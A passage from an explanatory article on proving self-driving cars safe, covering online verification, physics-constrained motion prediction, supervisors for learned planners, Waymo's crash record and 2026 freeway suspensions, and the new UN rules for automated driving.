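More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. The longest of these would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by about 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly have noticed, but a driver close behind might have. Most of the unnecessary interventions happened because traffic rules were missing, which better equations of motion would not fix.

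*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports studies with an adaptive cruise control in which the safety layer made people feel safer and more comfortable. The best-known paper on the method, by Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 and used simulations based on recorded drives in Munich. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looked three to six seconds ahead and prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

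Other groups have since tested related designs. In the PRORETA 5 project, Maldonado, Clemens and colleagues (2024) put logic-based safety functions into a prototype car and drove it in urban scenarios. These functions check the path from a planner that relies on predictions of what other road users will most likely do. The drives support the general design, but they were not a large trial of the Munich method in public traffic.

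### Predicting steering instead of position

Online verification covers every legal move by other road users, but a planner also needs estimates of which moves are likely. A car that treated all of them as equally likely would have trouble merging onto a motorway. Neural networks can learn to predict likely moves from recorded traffic, but a network that outputs positions directly may predict that a car will jump sideways.

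Physics-constrained motion prediction avoids this by dividing the task, as Drgoňa and colleagues explain. A network looks at another car's recent movement and surroundings and predicts how its driver will steer and accelerate. Equations of motion then turn those controls into a path. A simple version of the equations is

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = v tan(δ)/L,  v′ = α

where x and y give the car's position, θ its heading, v its speed and L the distance between its axles. The network predicts only the steering angle δ and the acceleration α. Suppose it predicts that a car travelling at 10 m/s will steer by 5 degrees and brake at 2 m/s². If L is 2.8 metres, the car travels 9 metres in the next second and turns by about 16 degrees.

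Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the resulting path and the recorded one. It starts with short predictions and gradually extends them. The equations stay in the running system, so this is an example of physics in the architecture.

The predicted path has to obey the equations, which makes it possible but not necessarily correct. If the predicted acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², the position is wrong by half a metre after one second and by 4.5 metres after three. The equations also allow any steering angle, so the software has to keep the network's outputs within realistic limits. This simple version assumes the tyres don't slip, so it can't describe a skid.

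The method also adds a conformal error bound to each prediction, which is valid only if the traffic resembles the calibration data. The bound helps in choosing a comfortable plan, but the check against all legal movements is still needed to determine whether the plan is safe. For an investigator, a prediction such as "this car will brake at 2 m/s²" is easier to understand than a list of positions, but it doesn't explain why the network expected the car to brake.

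### Learned drivers with rule-based checks

Car makers have a practical reason to check a learned planner separately. ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronic systems in cars, grades components by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Moller and colleagues explain that the standard relies on traceable designs and predictable behaviour, which learned planners often lack. Developers can instead leave the planner ungraded and have a graded supervisor check each plan before the car carries it out.

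Nvidia says its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for the main driving and runs a conventional safety system in parallel as a guardrail. The human driver must still supervise. This arrangement resembles the designs above, but proving it safe would also require a model of traffic, a precise specification, and a demonstration that the guardrail enforces the specification whatever the learned system does.

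A high ASIL grade doesn't supply this either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish hardware and software faults from bad driving decisions. A program can run exactly as intended and still steer a car into a lorry because its developers chose the wrong rule.

Moller and colleagues compared their supervisor's speed on a processor designed for cars and on a desktop computer. The car processor checked each planned path in 1.1 milliseconds on average and never took more than about 1.2 milliseconds in their comparison. The desktop averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5. The car processor is the better choice for a safety check because its timing is more predictable.

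The automotive processor was too limited to run a full collision check based on reachable sets. The 2025 version checked whether the car could physically follow a path and whether the path seemed plausible, but it ignored obstacles, so it could approve a smooth path into a stopped lorry. It had been tested on prerecorded inputs but not yet in a vehicle.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the full check to a large language model that suggests driving actions. The software checks the suggestions in order until it can verify one as safe, and calculates an emergency manoeuvre in parallel. The guarantee depends on the models of the car and of other road users, not on the language model.

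No proof in this section covers a production car's cameras, learned driving and surrounding traffic together. The evidence that such cars are safe comes mainly from testing and operation.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide some of the best operating evidence. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

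An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

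The comparison is imperfect because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's cars also drove mostly on slower city streets and not on motorways, so the study provides little evidence about motorway driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant software changes make firm conclusions difficult.

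Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Under the first RSS rule, the other driver would normally be responsible.

When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was usually because they drove too cautiously. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it had no permission to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no hard shoulder. A little over two minutes later, a car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A stationary car satisfies the stopped-lorry theorem even if it has stopped somewhere dangerous. Online verification tries to prevent this by requiring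 a suitable place to stop, but someone still has to define which places are suitable.

### The construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its service on city streets continued.

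This was the second suspension of the year. In May, Waymo had paused its freeway rides to improve how the cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). The rides began to return in late July. California's regulator says the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes.

Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to its injury-crash figures. The 82% reduction can be accurate and the regulator's concern still justified, because a crash rate measures only past harm, and a car driving among road workers creates a risk even if it hits no one.

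Equations of motion alone would not have ruled out these failures. A car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle, respond correctly to its brakes and follow a smooth path while driving in a closed lane. A model monitor would raise no alarm, as with a missed pedestrian. The specification "never hit anything" would also hold until someone stepped in front of the car.

Engineers could add the rule "never enter a closed area" and prove that the car can always stop before one. The proof would be much like the braking proof, with the edge of the closure replacing the lorry. But the car would have to recognise that edge from cones, signs, barriers or a person waving a flag, which may differ from the map. The proof would therefore need a perception contract for temporary closures, which would be hard to write for the same reason as one for pedestrians.

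A driver may be able to overtake the patrol cars without a collision, but the police are there to stop drivers from overtaking. Avoiding this mistake requires a rule about what the police are trying to do, as well as a prediction of where their cars might go.

### What the UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover driver assistance systems, which a person has to supervise.

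The forum put the same requirements into two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules accept each other's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's report gave a date about a month after the vote.

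The evidence they require falls into four main groups, described by WAM and in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026):

- an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use

Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. According to a UN session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests.

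None of these summaries mentions formal proof. A manufacturer could probably include a proof in its safety case, for example that a supervisor always keeps the RSS distance. An assessor would then have to ask where the values for braking and response time came from, and what happens when the sensors miss a vehicle.

The rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can predict crashes accurately for one driving policy and still be wrong for its replacement. The new policy might confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't include. The simulator's credibility would therefore need to be checked again after a major change to the driving software.

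A competent human driver is also a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. A car could crash far less often than that average driver and still do something a competent driver would avoid, such as driving into a marked construction closure.
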